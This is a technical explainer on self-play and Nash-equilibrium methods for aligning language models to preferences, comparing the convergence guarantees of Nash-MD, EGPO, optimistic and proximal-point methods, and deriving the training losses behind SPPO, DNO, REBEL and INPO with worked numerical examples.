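Averaging the parameters of past models gives a single network, but its distribution of responses generally differs from the mixture's. Munos and colleagues tried a moving average of past parameters, which they describe as a first-order approximation to the mixture. One could also train a new model on samples from the mixture, but this would introduce another approximation. Most later work instead changes the update so that the final policy converges, a property called *last-iterate convergence*.

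### A penalty that pulls the policy back

The first remedy adds a KL penalty to the game. Each player pays for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, at a rate τ > 0:

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

This *regularized preference game* is still symmetric, and Munos and colleagues prove that it has exactly one equilibrium, π_τ. Papers also write the penalty strength as β or α. The equilibrium satisfies

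π_τ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π_τ) / τ ).

It therefore reweights the reference probabilities in favor of responses that do well against π_τ itself. It stays close to the reference when τ is large, and the win rates dominate as τ shrinks.

In the original game, each update pushes the policy around the equilibrium, and a step of any finite size overshoots slightly outwards. The penalty helps with convergence because it always pulls inwards, which can outweigh the overshoot.

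Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, applies this pull to the opponent as well. Each round first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference,

π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ),

and then takes an exponential-weights step from this mixture, with the mixture as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π̃_t) ).

A geometric mixture multiplies probabilities instead of adding them, so a response is likely under the mixture only if it is reasonably likely under both policies. Nash-MD needs only the current policy and the reference policy, no matter how long training runs.

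The analysis shows that every round satisfies

KL(π_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The first term shrinks the distance by a fixed share, and the second is an error from the step size. With a constant η, the bound levels off at 2η/τ. If η instead falls as 2/(τ(t+2)), the distance after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). This bound holds for the final policy and doesn't depend on the number of responses, but it depends heavily on τ. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.01, Nash-MD needs about 80,000 rounds with τ = 0.1 and about 8 million with τ = 0.01.

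### What the penalty costs

The final policy now converges, but to the solution of a different game. With a uniform reference, the running example has these solutions:

| Penalty | Solution (A, B, C) | Exploitability in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 30.6%, 42.7%, 26.7% | 0.023 |
| τ = 0.01 | 38.6%, 41.3%, 20.1% | 0.0017 |
| None | 40%, 40%, 20% | 0 |

With τ = 0.1, the solution is only about a third less exploitable than the uniform policy, whose exploitability is 0.033. Always answering B beats this solution 52.3% of the time.

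The loss can be much greater when the reference makes a good response rare. If we take logarithms in the formula for π_τ, average them once under an opponent π and once under π_τ, and subtract, we get

P(π ≻ π_τ) − 1/2 = τ [ KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_τ) − KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) ].

An opponent's win rate against the solution can therefore exceed 50% by at most τ times the opponent's divergence from the reference. If an opponent always gives the same response, and the reference assigns that response a probability of one in a million, the opponent's divergence is 13.8. With τ = 0.01, it could win up to 63.8% of comparisons. With τ = 0.1, the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the win rate at all.

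Not everyone regards this as a defect. Munos and colleagues introduce the penalty for cases where the preference model is more accurate on responses like the reference policy's, or where the trained policy should stay close to one known to be safe. The policy doesn't need to match an opponent that wins by exploiting the preference model's errors. On that view, the regularized game is the right target, even though its solution no longer has the property that motivated the approach, a win rate of at least half against every opponent. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty is unnecessary because each update already keeps the new policy close to the previous one. However, many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference.

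### Steps that look ahead

Another remedy changes the update step rather than the game. An ordinary self-play step is always slightly out of date, because it improves the policy against π_t while the opponent receives the same update. An *extragradient* method first takes a trial step from π_t to predict the opponent's next policy. It then returns to π_t and takes the real step, using the rewards against the trial policy.

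Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, combine this with the KL penalty. The full update is

trial step: π_{t+1/2}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ),

real step: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp( η P(y ≻ π_{t+1/2}) ).

The two lines differ only in the opponent. Setting τ = 0 in the running example isolates the effect of looking ahead. From the uniform policy with η = 2, the trial step leads to (0.311, 0.356, 0.333), the point where the ordinary step ended. Against that policy the rewards are 0.469, 0.535 and 0.491. C's reward is lower than it was against the uniform policy because B, which beats C, has become more common. The real step leads to (0.314, 0.358, 0.328). It reduces the divergence from the equilibrium from 0.0437 to 0.0423, whereas the ordinary step raised it to 0.0452. Near the equilibrium, each step reduces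 the divergence by about 3%.

With the penalty, Zhou and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the distance to π_τ by at most 1 − ητ. This is *linear convergence*, meaning each additional digit of accuracy takes the same number of rounds. When the estimated rewards are noisy, the policy converges at the same rate until it reaches an error proportional to the noise variance. For the original game, they start from a uniform reference and set τ in proportion to the desired accuracy ε. It then takes on the order of 1/(ηε) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, for the final policy to have a duality gap of at most ε.

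These rates are less useful for language models than they appear, because the proof requires a learning rate η ≤ 1/(τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses, and the number of rounds grows in proportion to N. With three responses, η can be about 0.14. If the responses are all 500-token texts, N has about 2,350 digits. The bound for ordinary exponential weights depended on N only through ln N.

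An extragradient round also needs two sets of comparisons, one for each opponent. *Optimistic* methods save one of them by using the previous round's rewards to predict the next. In its simplest form the update counts the latest rewards twice and subtracts the ones before:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η [ 2r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y) ] ).

Zhang and colleagues' method, ONPO, uses a two-step version of this idea. They prove that the duality gap of the average policy falls as 1/T instead of 1/√T. For three responses and an exploitability of 0.01, a standard regret bound for such methods gives a few hundred rounds, compared with 5,500 for ordinary exponential weights. The theorem still covers only the average policy, but their implementation returns the final one.

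Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that, with optimistic weights and no penalty, the policy being trained converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game after an initial phase, provided some equilibrium has full support, as in the running example. The learning rate η must be below 1/(2L), where L is the largest distance of any win rate from 1/2. In the example, this bound is 2.5.

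The initial phase can be very long, because a response that the equilibrium needs may become extremely rare while the policy cycles among the others, and it then takes many rounds to recover. Chen and colleagues' bound on the length of this phase grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest probability in the equilibrium, a factor of about 15,600 when that probability is 20%. In an equilibrium over N texts, the smallest probability is at most 1/N, so the factor is at least N^6 and the bound is too large to be useful when N is large. Chen and colleagues say their bounds are probably loose, and in their simulated games with ten responses the method converged linearly. They lacked the resources to test it on a language model.

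*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by some of the same researchers showing that the final policy of optimistic weights can take arbitrarily long to converge, so no bound on its convergence time can hold for all games of a given size.

### Moving the reference

A *proximal-point* method keeps the penalty but removes the bias by updating the reference. It solves the regularized game, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. This works because of the identity that measured the cost of the penalty. If we take the equilibrium π* of the original game as the opponent, the left-hand side can't be negative, since π* wins at least half the time. Therefore

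KL(π* ‖ π_τ) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref).

For any τ, the solution of each regularized game is closer to π* than the game's reference was, unless the solution and the reference are the same. In the running example with τ = 0.1, solving the first game cuts the divergence from 0.0437 to 0.0233. Solving each later game multiplies the divergence by about 0.56, so it is about 0.0001 after ten games. A larger τ makes each game easier to solve but moves the policy less.

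Two methods bring this idea to language models. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) solves each regularized game with *magnetic mirror descent*, which uses a second KL term to draw the policy towards the current reference, called the "magnet". The distance to π_τ shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + ητ) per round if η is small enough relative to τ. MPO moves the magnet after a fixed number of rounds because it's hard to tell when a game has been solved.

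*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) does not prescribe an algorithm for solving the regularized games. It proves that the final policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game even if each regularized game is solved only approximately, provided that the error in the t-th game shrinks as 1/t⁴. It says that MPO's theorems require exact solutions, although the published MPO paper refers to an additional theorem for approximate ones.

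COMAL's convergence theorem also assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. A language model usually gives every text at least a tiny probability, but an equilibrium can't give any to a text that loses to it on average, so one nonsensical text is enough to violate the assumption. Liu and colleagues call the assumption mild, and it is weaker than some in earlier work. Without it, the inequality above still holds, so each exact solution still brings the policy closer to π*, but the proof no longer shows that the policy reaches π*.

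Liu and colleagues also ran five methods on a three-way cycle with win rates of 90%, 90% and 80%. Exponential weights, SPPO and an iterated version of DPO (a common method for training directly on preference pairs) all circled away from the equilibrium. INPO (Iterative Nash Policy Optimization, 2024), which uses a fixed reference, settled on a policy that remained exploitable. Only COMAL reached the equilibrium. Their language-model runs lasted 18 iterations and started a new regularized game every six, so each run included only three games, which is far from the limit that a convergence theorem describes.

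### The rates side by side

In this table, T is the number of rounds, N the number of responses and ε the target duality gap. Rates for the original game refer to the duality gap, and rates for the regularized game refer to the KL divergence from its solution. Logarithmic factors are mostly omitted.

| Method | Rate | Which policy converges | Game solved | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights (SPO, SPPO) | 1/√T | Average | Original | η suited to T |
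| Optimistic mirror descent (ONPO) | 1/T | Average | Original | η at most a constant |
| Mirror descent with a KL penalty | (1 − ητ/2)^T | Final | Regularized | η ≤ τ/(τ² + 1/2) |
| Nash-MD | 1/(τ²T) | Final | Regularized | η falls as 1/t |
| EGPO | (1 − ητ)^T | Final | Regularized | η ≤ 1/(τ + 2N + 1) |
| EGPO with a tiny penalty | ε after about 1/(ηε) rounds | Final | Original | Same limit on η; ε chosen in advance |
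| Optimistic weights | Linear after an initial phase | Final | Original | Full-support equilibrium |
| COMAL and MPO with a moving reference | Converges, no general rate | Final | Original | Full support (COMAL); nearly solved inner games |

Several of these methods approximate the original game by making the penalty small. Cai and colleagues point out that when the penalty depends on a run length or accuracy chosen in advance, the guarantee covers only the end of the run, so a trivial method could match it by running any no-regret algorithm and outputting the average in the last round. They ask for a guarantee that holds at every round, and they achieve a rate of log N / T.

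In this construction, each player plays the running average of the policies an ordinary algorithm produces. Because win rates are linear in the opponent's policy, the player can subtract successive rewards to recover what the algorithm needs for its next update. This settles a question in game theory, but the final policy is still a mixture of past policies, so deploying it as a language model would require storing or imitating that mixture.

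### Does plain mirror descent converge in the regularized game?

The literature disagrees about the third row of the table. The update is the ordinary exponential-weights step plus the penalty:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ).

It is EGPO's trial step used on its own, and it differs from Nash-MD only in that the opponent is the current policy rather than the geometric mixture. In their comparison of methods, Zhou and colleagues list only the average of its past policies as converging. They list INPO, which they describe as a minor modification of the same update, as converging in the last iterate. Zhang and colleagues also report last-iterate convergence for INPO and attribute it to the curvature that the KL terms add to the game.

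The conflict comes from different theorems with different assumptions.

- The general regret bound for mirror descent allows any sequence of opponents. It doesn't use the fact that the opponent is a copy of the learner in a game with a penalty, so it yields a result only for the average.
- INPO's theorem assumes that the log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference stays bounded throughout training. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified this and that it is not easy to ensure.
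- A result for MTPO, a related method for conversations with several turns, gives last-iterate convergence at a speed that, as Munos and colleagues note, depends on the smallest nonzero probability under the reference. For long texts this is astronomically small.
- Liu and colleagues assume only a small fixed step, η ≤ τ/(τ² + 1/2), and prove linear convergence of the final policy. Neither the log-ratio nor the smallest probability enters the rate.

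The last result shows that, with a small enough step, plain mirror descent does converge in the last iterate on the regularized game. Wang and colleagues' paper also supports this, showing that magnetic mirror descent with learning rate η is plain mirror descent on the regularized game with learning rate η/(1 + ητ). Zhou and colleagues list MPO as converging in the last iterate, so with a fixed reference the two entries describe the same update. Their simulations agree: mirror descent did about as well as EGPO when the penalty was large, and EGPO's advantage was greatest at the smallest penalty they tried, 0.01.

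The theorem's limit on the learning rate makes convergence slow when the penalty τ is small. With τ = 0.1, the learning rate can be at most about 0.2, and about 230 rounds are enough to cut the divergence tenfold. With τ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.02, and the same reduction takes about 23,000 rounds.

The true limit on the learning rate can be much higher. In the running example with τ = 0.01, it is about η = 2.5 under a linear approximation. A policy near the solution spirals inwards below that value and outwards above it. A learning rate of 2 therefore works with even this small penalty, although it led away from the equilibrium without one. With τ = 0.001, the limit drops to about 0.25, and a learning rate of 2 fails again.

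*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off when training adjusts a policy's parameters instead of its probabilities directly. Its proof that the last policy converges under plain self-play requires a sufficiently strong penalty. Adding a second penalty that ties the policy to a recent version of itself, as in a proximal-point method, removes that requirement. In the practical version, Nash Prox, this recent version is a moving average of the model's past parameters, so training needs one extra model rather than a copy from every round.

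## How is a self-play step turned into a loss for a language model?

The updates so far are formulas for the new probability of every response. We can't set these probabilities directly in a language model, because it computes them from billions of parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps that lower a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model is from some target on a batch of texts. Self-play therefore needs a loss that is lowest when the model matches the updated policy.

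For the exponential-weights update, the target is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η r_t(y)) / Z_t, where Z_t = Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η r_t(y)).

Two quantities here are out of reach. The normalizing constant Z_t is a sum over every possible text, and the exact reward r_t(y) requires the judge to compare y with every possible text. But the probability of any one text is easy to get, because the model gives each token a probability and the logarithms simply add up. For a sampled text we can therefore compute the *log-ratio*

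ρ(y) = log( π(y) / π_t(y) ),

where π is the model in training and π_t is a frozen copy from the start of the round. After an exact update, every text satisfies

ρ(y) = η r_t(y) − log Z_t.

The methods in this section treat this equation as a regression problem by adjusting the parameters until it roughly holds on a batch of sampled texts. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Direct Nash Optimization* that a regression can take many steps on one fixed batch, while the reinforcement learning algorithms that SPO used need fresh samples from the policy as it changes.

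### Estimating a win rate from a few samples

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed SPPO independently of SPO, which has the same full name. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, they draw K responses to each prompt from π_t and have a judge compare every pair. They estimate a response's win rate as its average result against all K, counting its comparison with itself as a tie.

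In the running example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 70%. Suppose the policy is uniform and five draws give A, B, B, C and C.

| Response | Results against A, B, B, C, C | Estimate | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.467 |
| B | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.533 |
| C | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.500 |

The estimate for B is a little too high, and C looks no better than A because the sample contains two Bs, which usually beat C. A sample of two As, two Bs and one C, which occurs in about 12% of samples of five, would have matched the minimax winner. All three estimates would then have been 0.5, and the learner would have left its policy unchanged.

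With five draws, the standard error of A's estimate is about 0.05 if the judge returns probabilities and about 0.2 if it returns only a winner. The largest gap between any two true rewards is only 0.067. A neural network can average out some of the noise over thousands of prompts, provided what it learns on one prompt carries over to others.

Counting a response's tie with itself also pulls its estimated win rate towards 1/2. On average, this multiplies the distance from 1/2 by (K − 1)/K, which has the same effect as a smaller learning rate. SPO avoids this by comparing each response only with the others.

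Five responses make 10 pairs, so the roughly 20,000 prompts in one SPPO iteration need about 200,000 comparisons. The number of pairs grows with the square of K, the number of responses per prompt. Halving the error in the estimated win rates takes about four times as many responses, and therefore roughly sixteen times as many comparisons. Wu and colleagues limit the computation by using PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters.

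### SPPO's loss and its constant

With an estimate r̂(y) in hand, SPPO fits the log-ratio by least squares. The ideal loss is the average over y drawn from π_t of

( ρ(y) − [ η r_t(y) − log Z_t ] )².

It is zero exactly when π is the updated policy. One could estimate Z_t from further samples, but Wu and colleagues replace log Z_t with η/2, which gives

( ρ(y) − η [ r̂(y) − 1/2 ] )².

A response's probability should rise if it wins more than half the time, fall if it wins less than half, and stay the same if it wins exactly half.

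The lower and upper bounds on log Z_t from the earlier proofs show how good the replacement is:

η/2 ≤ log Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8.

The constant η/2 is therefore never too high, and it is too low by at most η²/8. The largest possible target η(r − 1/2) is η/2, so the error is at most η/4 times that target, or 1% of it when η = 0.04. In the running example, the approximation is good even with η = 2, because all the rewards are close to 1/2. At the uniform policy, log Z_t is 1.0015, and SPPO would use 1.

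In their experiments, however, Wu and colleagues set η = 1000. This makes the upper bound useless, but no reward exceeds 1, so log Z_t still lies between 500 and 1000. They work out two extreme cases in an appendix. If one coin flip per pair permanently decides which response is better, then with many responses every win rate approaches 1/2, and log Z_t approaches η/2. If the responses have a strict ranking, their win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and log Z_t is log((e^η − 1)/η), which is 0.54 for η = 1 and about 993 for η = 1000. They chose η/2 because intransitive preferences partly motivated the method.

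At η = 1000, the approximation is accurate only if almost every response wins almost exactly half the time. If 1% of the policy's samples have a win rate of 80% or more, those samples alone make log Z_t at least 800 + log 0.01, or about 795. An exact update would then lower the probability of a response that wins 70% of the time, since 700 − 795 = −95, but SPPO's target for that response is +200. Keeping the error in log Z_t below 1 would require the win rates to have a standard deviation of about 0.0014 or less, which would leave hardly anything to learn.

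Many of the targets are also impossible to reach. With K = 5, the highest possible estimated win rate is 0.9, because each response is also compared with itself and that counts as a tie. The target for an estimate of 0.9 is a log-ratio of 400. If the model gives each token of a 500-token response a probability of one half, the response's log-probability is −347, and raising it by 400 would take the response's probability above 1.

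An exact step with η = 1000 would be close to a best reply to the current policy, and repeated best replies can cycle forever. Fortunately, training doesn't take the exact step. Wu and colleagues make one pass over each iteration's prompts, with an optimizer learning rate (a separate quantity from η) of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the log-ratios presumably stay far short of their targets. While they do, the loss pushes each response's probability up or down roughly in proportion to r̂(y) − 1/2, and how far the policy moves depends on the optimizer and on when training stops. In practice, SPPO's update is thus closer to a policy-gradient step, a standard method in reinforcement learning, than to the exponential-weights update with the stated η.

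Wu and colleagues point out the connection to policy gradients and use it to defend the constant, which they see as a baseline that reduces noise and needn't be exact. At the start of an iteration, this holds if the responses are random draws from π_t, because the effect of any constant then averages out. But the experiments use only the best and worst of the five responses, to match earlier methods that train on pairs, and with that selection the constant matters. If they had used 993, the value for a strict ranking, a response that won every comparison would have had a target of 900 − 993 = −93, and training would have lowered the probability of every response in the data.

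The selection also exaggerates the win rates. A response is more likely to come out best of five when the other four happen to be ones it tends to beat, so the estimates for winners are too high on average and those for losers too low. This may do little harm, because the method doesn't seem to depend on accurate estimates. When Wu and colleagues estimated the win rates from the selected pair alone, the final benchmark score was almost the same as with all five responses (28.3% against 28.5%).

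### Cancelling the constant

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) gets rid of Z_t altogether. The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when we subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another:

ρ(y) − ρ(y') = η [ r_t(y) − r_t(y') ].

The equation for pairs is equivalent to the original one. If it holds for every pair, then ρ(y) equals η r_t(y) plus a constant, and that constant must be −log Z_t because probabilities add up to 1.

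Rosset and colleagues fit the difference with a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for predicting probabilities. Let σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and let β = 1/η. (Their paper calls this inverse η.) The target and the model's prediction are

z = σ( r_t(y) − r_t(y') ) and ẑ = σ( β [ ρ(y) − ρ(y') ] ),

and the loss is

−z log ẑ − (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ).

For a given z, this is lowest when ẑ = z. Since σ is strictly increasing, the two expressions inside it must then be equal, which is the equation above.

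The target z depends on how well each response does against the policy as a whole, so it can differ from the judge's preference between the two responses. At the uniform policy in the running example, B's reward is 0.067 higher than A's, so the target for B against A is σ(0.067), or 0.517. DNO therefore raises B's probability relative to A's, even though the judge prefers B to A only 40% of the time.

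One reason Wu and colleagues give for not cancelling the constant is that a loss on differences doesn't constrain the level of the two log-ratios. If the data contain only one or two pairs per prompt, the model can widen the gap by lowering the probability of both responses, as long as it lowers the worse one further, and the lost probability goes to texts that nobody has compared. They cite evidence that DPO, whose loss also depends only on the difference, lowers the probability of the losing responses while barely changing that of the winning ones. SPPO's loss sets a target for each response separately, so it must replace log Z_t with a number.

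Rosset and colleagues also show that an exact step always beats its predecessor. The exponential-weights update is the policy that maximizes P(π ≻ π_t) − β KL(π ‖ π_t). Staying at π_t would score exactly 1/2, so the maximum is at least that, and therefore

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + β KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

They call this monotonic improvement and argue that it makes the final policies usable even though the convergence guarantee covers only the average. In a cycle, though, each policy can beat its predecessor without getting closer to the equilibrium. In the running example with η = 2, the first step produces a policy that beats the uniform one 50.15% of the time but is farther from the equilibrium.

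### DNO-Prct, the version that can be run

The DNO loss still contains exact win rates, so Rosset and colleagues use a simpler procedure, DNO-Prct, in their experiments. In their main runs, they divide about 60,000 prompts into three parts and use one part per iteration. Each iteration has the following steps.

1. **Sampling.** They draw five responses to each prompt from π_t and add a sixth by a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, which they call the teacher.
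2. **Rating.** GPT-4-Turbo reads all six side by side and rates each on a six-point scale, for qualities such as correctness and conciseness.
3. **Pairing.** They form pairs of a better response y⁺ and a worse response y⁻. The better one must have a rating of 5 or 6 and lead by at least two points, or by one point if the policy wrote it. They also mix in some pairs from earlier iterations so that the policy doesn't fall back into old faults.
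4. **Training.** They make at most one pass over the new pairs with the loss of DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), using π_t as the reference policy:

−log σ( β̃ [ ρ(y⁺) − ρ(y⁻) ] ), with β̃ = 0.1 or 0.05.

After the last iteration, the procedure returns whichever policy does best on validation data.

The second step departs most from the theory. In the preference game, the reward changes with the policy, but there is no reason to expect a rating for correctness and conciseness to do so. If the ratings don't change, the procedure maximizes a fixed score. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, who re-implemented DNO-Prct, describe the ratings as a proxy for the ranking by win rate. The ratings are at least partly relative, perhaps because the judge sees all six responses together. In Rosset and colleagues' runs, the average rating of the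 teacher's responses fell from 4.99 to 4.59 as the policy improved, although those responses were fixed in advance. Rosset and colleagues don't know why the ratings fell.

The teacher also makes this less of a self-play method than the name suggests. In the last round of data, 39,500 of the 50,400 new pairs compared a response from the policy with one from the teacher, and the policy's response was the better one in 32,400 of them. DNO's regression permits such pairs because, when the targets are exact win rates, the source of the responses matters only through how well they cover the relevant texts. But a policy that learns mainly from comparisons with one fixed opponent is learning to beat that opponent, which is different from learning to win at least half the time against any opponent.

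### Why win rates are too mild for the DPO loss

The DPO loss is the DNO loss with the target z set to 1. Win rates can't produce that target, because they lie between 0 and 1. Two of them differ by at most 1, so z, the sigmoid of their difference, is at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

Rosset and colleagues address this by multiplying every reward by a constant c and dividing η by c. This leaves the target policy unchanged, because the exponential-weights update depends on η and r_t only through their product. In the loss, however, the target becomes σ(c [r_t(y) − r_t(y')]), and the coefficient in front of the log-ratios increases from β to β̃ = cβ.

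| Difference in win rate | Target with c = 1 | Target with c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.067 (B and A at the uniform policy) | 0.517 | 0.661 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.99995 |

With c = 10, a target of 1 is nearly right for pairs with a large difference and badly wrong for close ones, which is why the third step uses the large-margin rule. A larger c would let us keep more pairs, but according to Rosset and colleagues' analysis, the regression would then need more data.

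The exact loss, with a target of 0.993, has a minimum where the log-ratios differ by the right amount. The DPO loss, with a target of 1, has no minimum, because the model can always lower it by pulling the two responses further apart. The slopes of the two losses differ by only 0.007 everywhere, so the losses are almost interchangeable early in training. Later, training on the exact loss would stop changing the policy, while training on the DPO loss would keep changing it, so how far the policy moves would depend on the number of training steps.

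As with SPPO, the implied step is very large. If β̃ = 0.1 and c = 10, then η = c/β̃ = 100, and two responses whose win rates differ by 0.5 should end up with log-ratios 50 apart. One pass over the data is unlikely to bring them close to that. How strict the filter is may not matter much. When Tsai and colleagues varied the required margin from one point to five, their benchmark win rate changed by at most 2.4 points.

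### One opponent at a time

Squared error allows a cheaper way to handle the win rates. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, start from the same difference of log-ratios but fit it by least squares, for any reward function r:

( (1/η) [ ρ(y) − ρ(y') ] − [ r(y) − r(y') ] )².

To apply this to a preference game, they draw a third response y'' from π_t as a common opponent and replace the difference in rewards with P(y ≻ y'') − P(y' ≻ y''). This takes two comparisons per pair, however many responses exist. They write payoffs as 2P − 1, which doubles the difference, so the same η gives a step twice as large in their paper as it does here.

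A single opponent y'' gives a very rough estimate of a win rate. This noise slows learning but doesn't change the best prediction, because the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the noisy targets, and their average over draws of y'' is exactly r_t(y) − r_t(y').

DNO's cross-entropy loss can't use the same shortcut, because it applies σ to the difference before averaging, and σ is curved. Suppose two win rates differ by 0.1 and c = 10, so the correct target is σ(1), or 0.73. If we instead used one yes-or-no verdict for each response, the difference would be 1, 0 or −1, giving targets of about 1, 0.5 and 0. These would average 0.55, and the model would learn a difference of 0.02 instead of 0.1. With c = 1, the error would be small, since σ is nearly straight between −1 and 1.

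Gao and colleagues used ordinary reward models in their summarization and chat experiments, so those don't test the preference version.

### A loss that needs only the verdict

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, go one step further and do without a separate opponent. Their method, INPO, solves the game with a KL penalty of strength τ, so the target policy lies partly in the direction of the reference policy. The log-ratio changes accordingly:

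h(y) = log π(y) − ητ log π_ref(y) − (1 − ητ) log π_t(y).

With τ = 0, this is just ρ(y). After an exact update, h(y) − h(y') = η [r_t(y) − r_t(y')], as before. (The paper again writes η for the inverse.) INPO draws two responses from π_t, asks the judge which is better, and minimizes

( h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) − η/2 )².

The right policy minimizes this loss even though the loss doesn't include the win rate. The target gap is η/2 for every pair, whether the better response wins 51% of the time or 99%.

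The running example shows why it works. At the uniform policy, the judge prefers A to B 60% of the time. The target for h(A) − h(B) is thus η/2 in 60% of these comparisons and −η/2 in the rest, which averages 0.1η. In the same way, the average target is 0.2η for B over C and 0.2η for C over A. No policy can meet all three, since the differences around a cycle must add up to zero and these add up to 0.5η. Least squares then settles on a compromise in which each response gets the average of its targets against all three, itself included:

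- A gets (0 + 0.1η − 0.2η)/3 = −0.033η.
- B gets (−0.1η + 0 + 0.2η)/3 = 0.033η.
- C gets (0.2η − 0.2η + 0)/3 = 0.

These are exactly η(r_t − 1/2) for the three responses. The regression recovers the win rates from the verdicts alone, because it averages them over opponents in proportion to how often each opponent appears. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, this loss equals the one with exact win rates up to a constant that doesn't depend on π.

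A similar calculation explains why iterated DPO can come so close to self-play. On the same random pairs and verdicts, the DPO loss fits Bradley-Terry scores, which here are about −0.13, 0.13 and 0. These scores are four times the numbers above. The factor is always about four when no response wins by much, so in that case a round of DPO on random pairs is nearly an exponential-weights step with η = 4/β̃. This lends some support to Rosset and colleagues' remark that a carefully designed iterative DPO could approach the equilibrium, though only on average, as with exponential weights.

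The equivalence that Zhang and colleagues prove depends on both responses being random draws from π_t, but their experiments don't meet this condition. For each prompt, they draw eight responses and use a knockout tournament to find a best and a worst response in eleven comparisons, rather than the 28 needed to compare every pair. They train on those two only if the best also beats the worst directly.

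Suppose that half of the policy's responses are good, half are bad, and a good one beats a bad one 60% of the time. Their win rates against the policy are 55% and 45%, so an exact step should move the two kinds apart by 0.1η, and random pairs would give this result. After the tournament, the good response wins about 84% of the pairs that contain one of each, instead of 60%, and the same loss moves the two kinds apart by about 0.34η. In this simple case, the selection acts like a learning rate more than three times as large. When many responses compete and preferences form cycles, the selection could also change the direction of the step, and the proof no longer rules that out.

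The table compares the five losses. "Difference" means the difference between the log-ratios of two responses to the same prompt.

| Method | What the loss fits | What it asks of the judge | Treatment of Z | Main approximations in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Each log-ratio to η(r̂ − 1/2), by squared error | All 10 pairs among 5 responses | Replaces log Z with η/2 | Constant far off at η = 1000; trains on best and worst of 5 |
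| DNO | Difference to the gap in win rates, by cross-entropy | Exact win rates | Cancels | Not practical as stated |
| DNO-Prct | Difference to a target of certainty, by the DPO loss | Ratings of 6 responses side by side | Cancels | Ratings for win rates; only large margins; a teacher's responses in many pairs |
| REBEL with preferences | Difference to the gap in results against a third response, by squared error | 2 comparisons per pair | Cancels | One random opponent for the whole policy |
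| INPO | Difference, adjusted for the reference policy, to η/2 in favor of the winner, by squared error | 1 verdict per pair in theory; 11 comparisons among 8 responses in the experiments | Cancels | Best and worst of 8 instead of random pairs |

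## What happens when group win rates are used as rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning?

We can use the win rates as rewards in a standard reinforcement learning program instead of fitting a regression to a fixed batch. Only the reward changes, so this is easy to add to existing training code. However, it is harder to say what this training maximizes, and common implementations differ from the update that the regret theorem covers.

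### SPO with a queue

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks. These tasks have no prompts, so any two trajectories can be compared. Their practical version of SPO keeps a queue of recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100, and repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy to get a new trajectory.
2. Compare it with every trajectory in the queue and take its win rate as the reward.
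3. Divide the reward equally among the trajectory's steps. If a trajectory of 1,000 steps wins 70% of its comparisons, each step earns 0.0007.
4. Update the policy with a standard algorithm, and replace the oldest trajectory in the queue with the new one.

At the end, they keep whichever policy does best on validation data, not the mixture that the theorem describes.

The update uses either PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which limits how far one update can change the probability of an action, or SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), which also rewards the policy for staying random. The *natural policy gradient* links these algorithms to the theory. It measures a step by how much the step changes the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters, and for some policy parameterizations it matches the exponential-weights update exactly. PPO approximates the natural policy gradient, and SAC approximates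 the exponential-weights update.

Splitting the reward equally across the steps doesn't identify which steps helped. It can also cause errors in the part of the algorithm that predicts future reward from the current state, since the true reward depends on the whole trajectory. Swamy and colleagues nevertheless found that splitting the reward this way sped up learning considerably.

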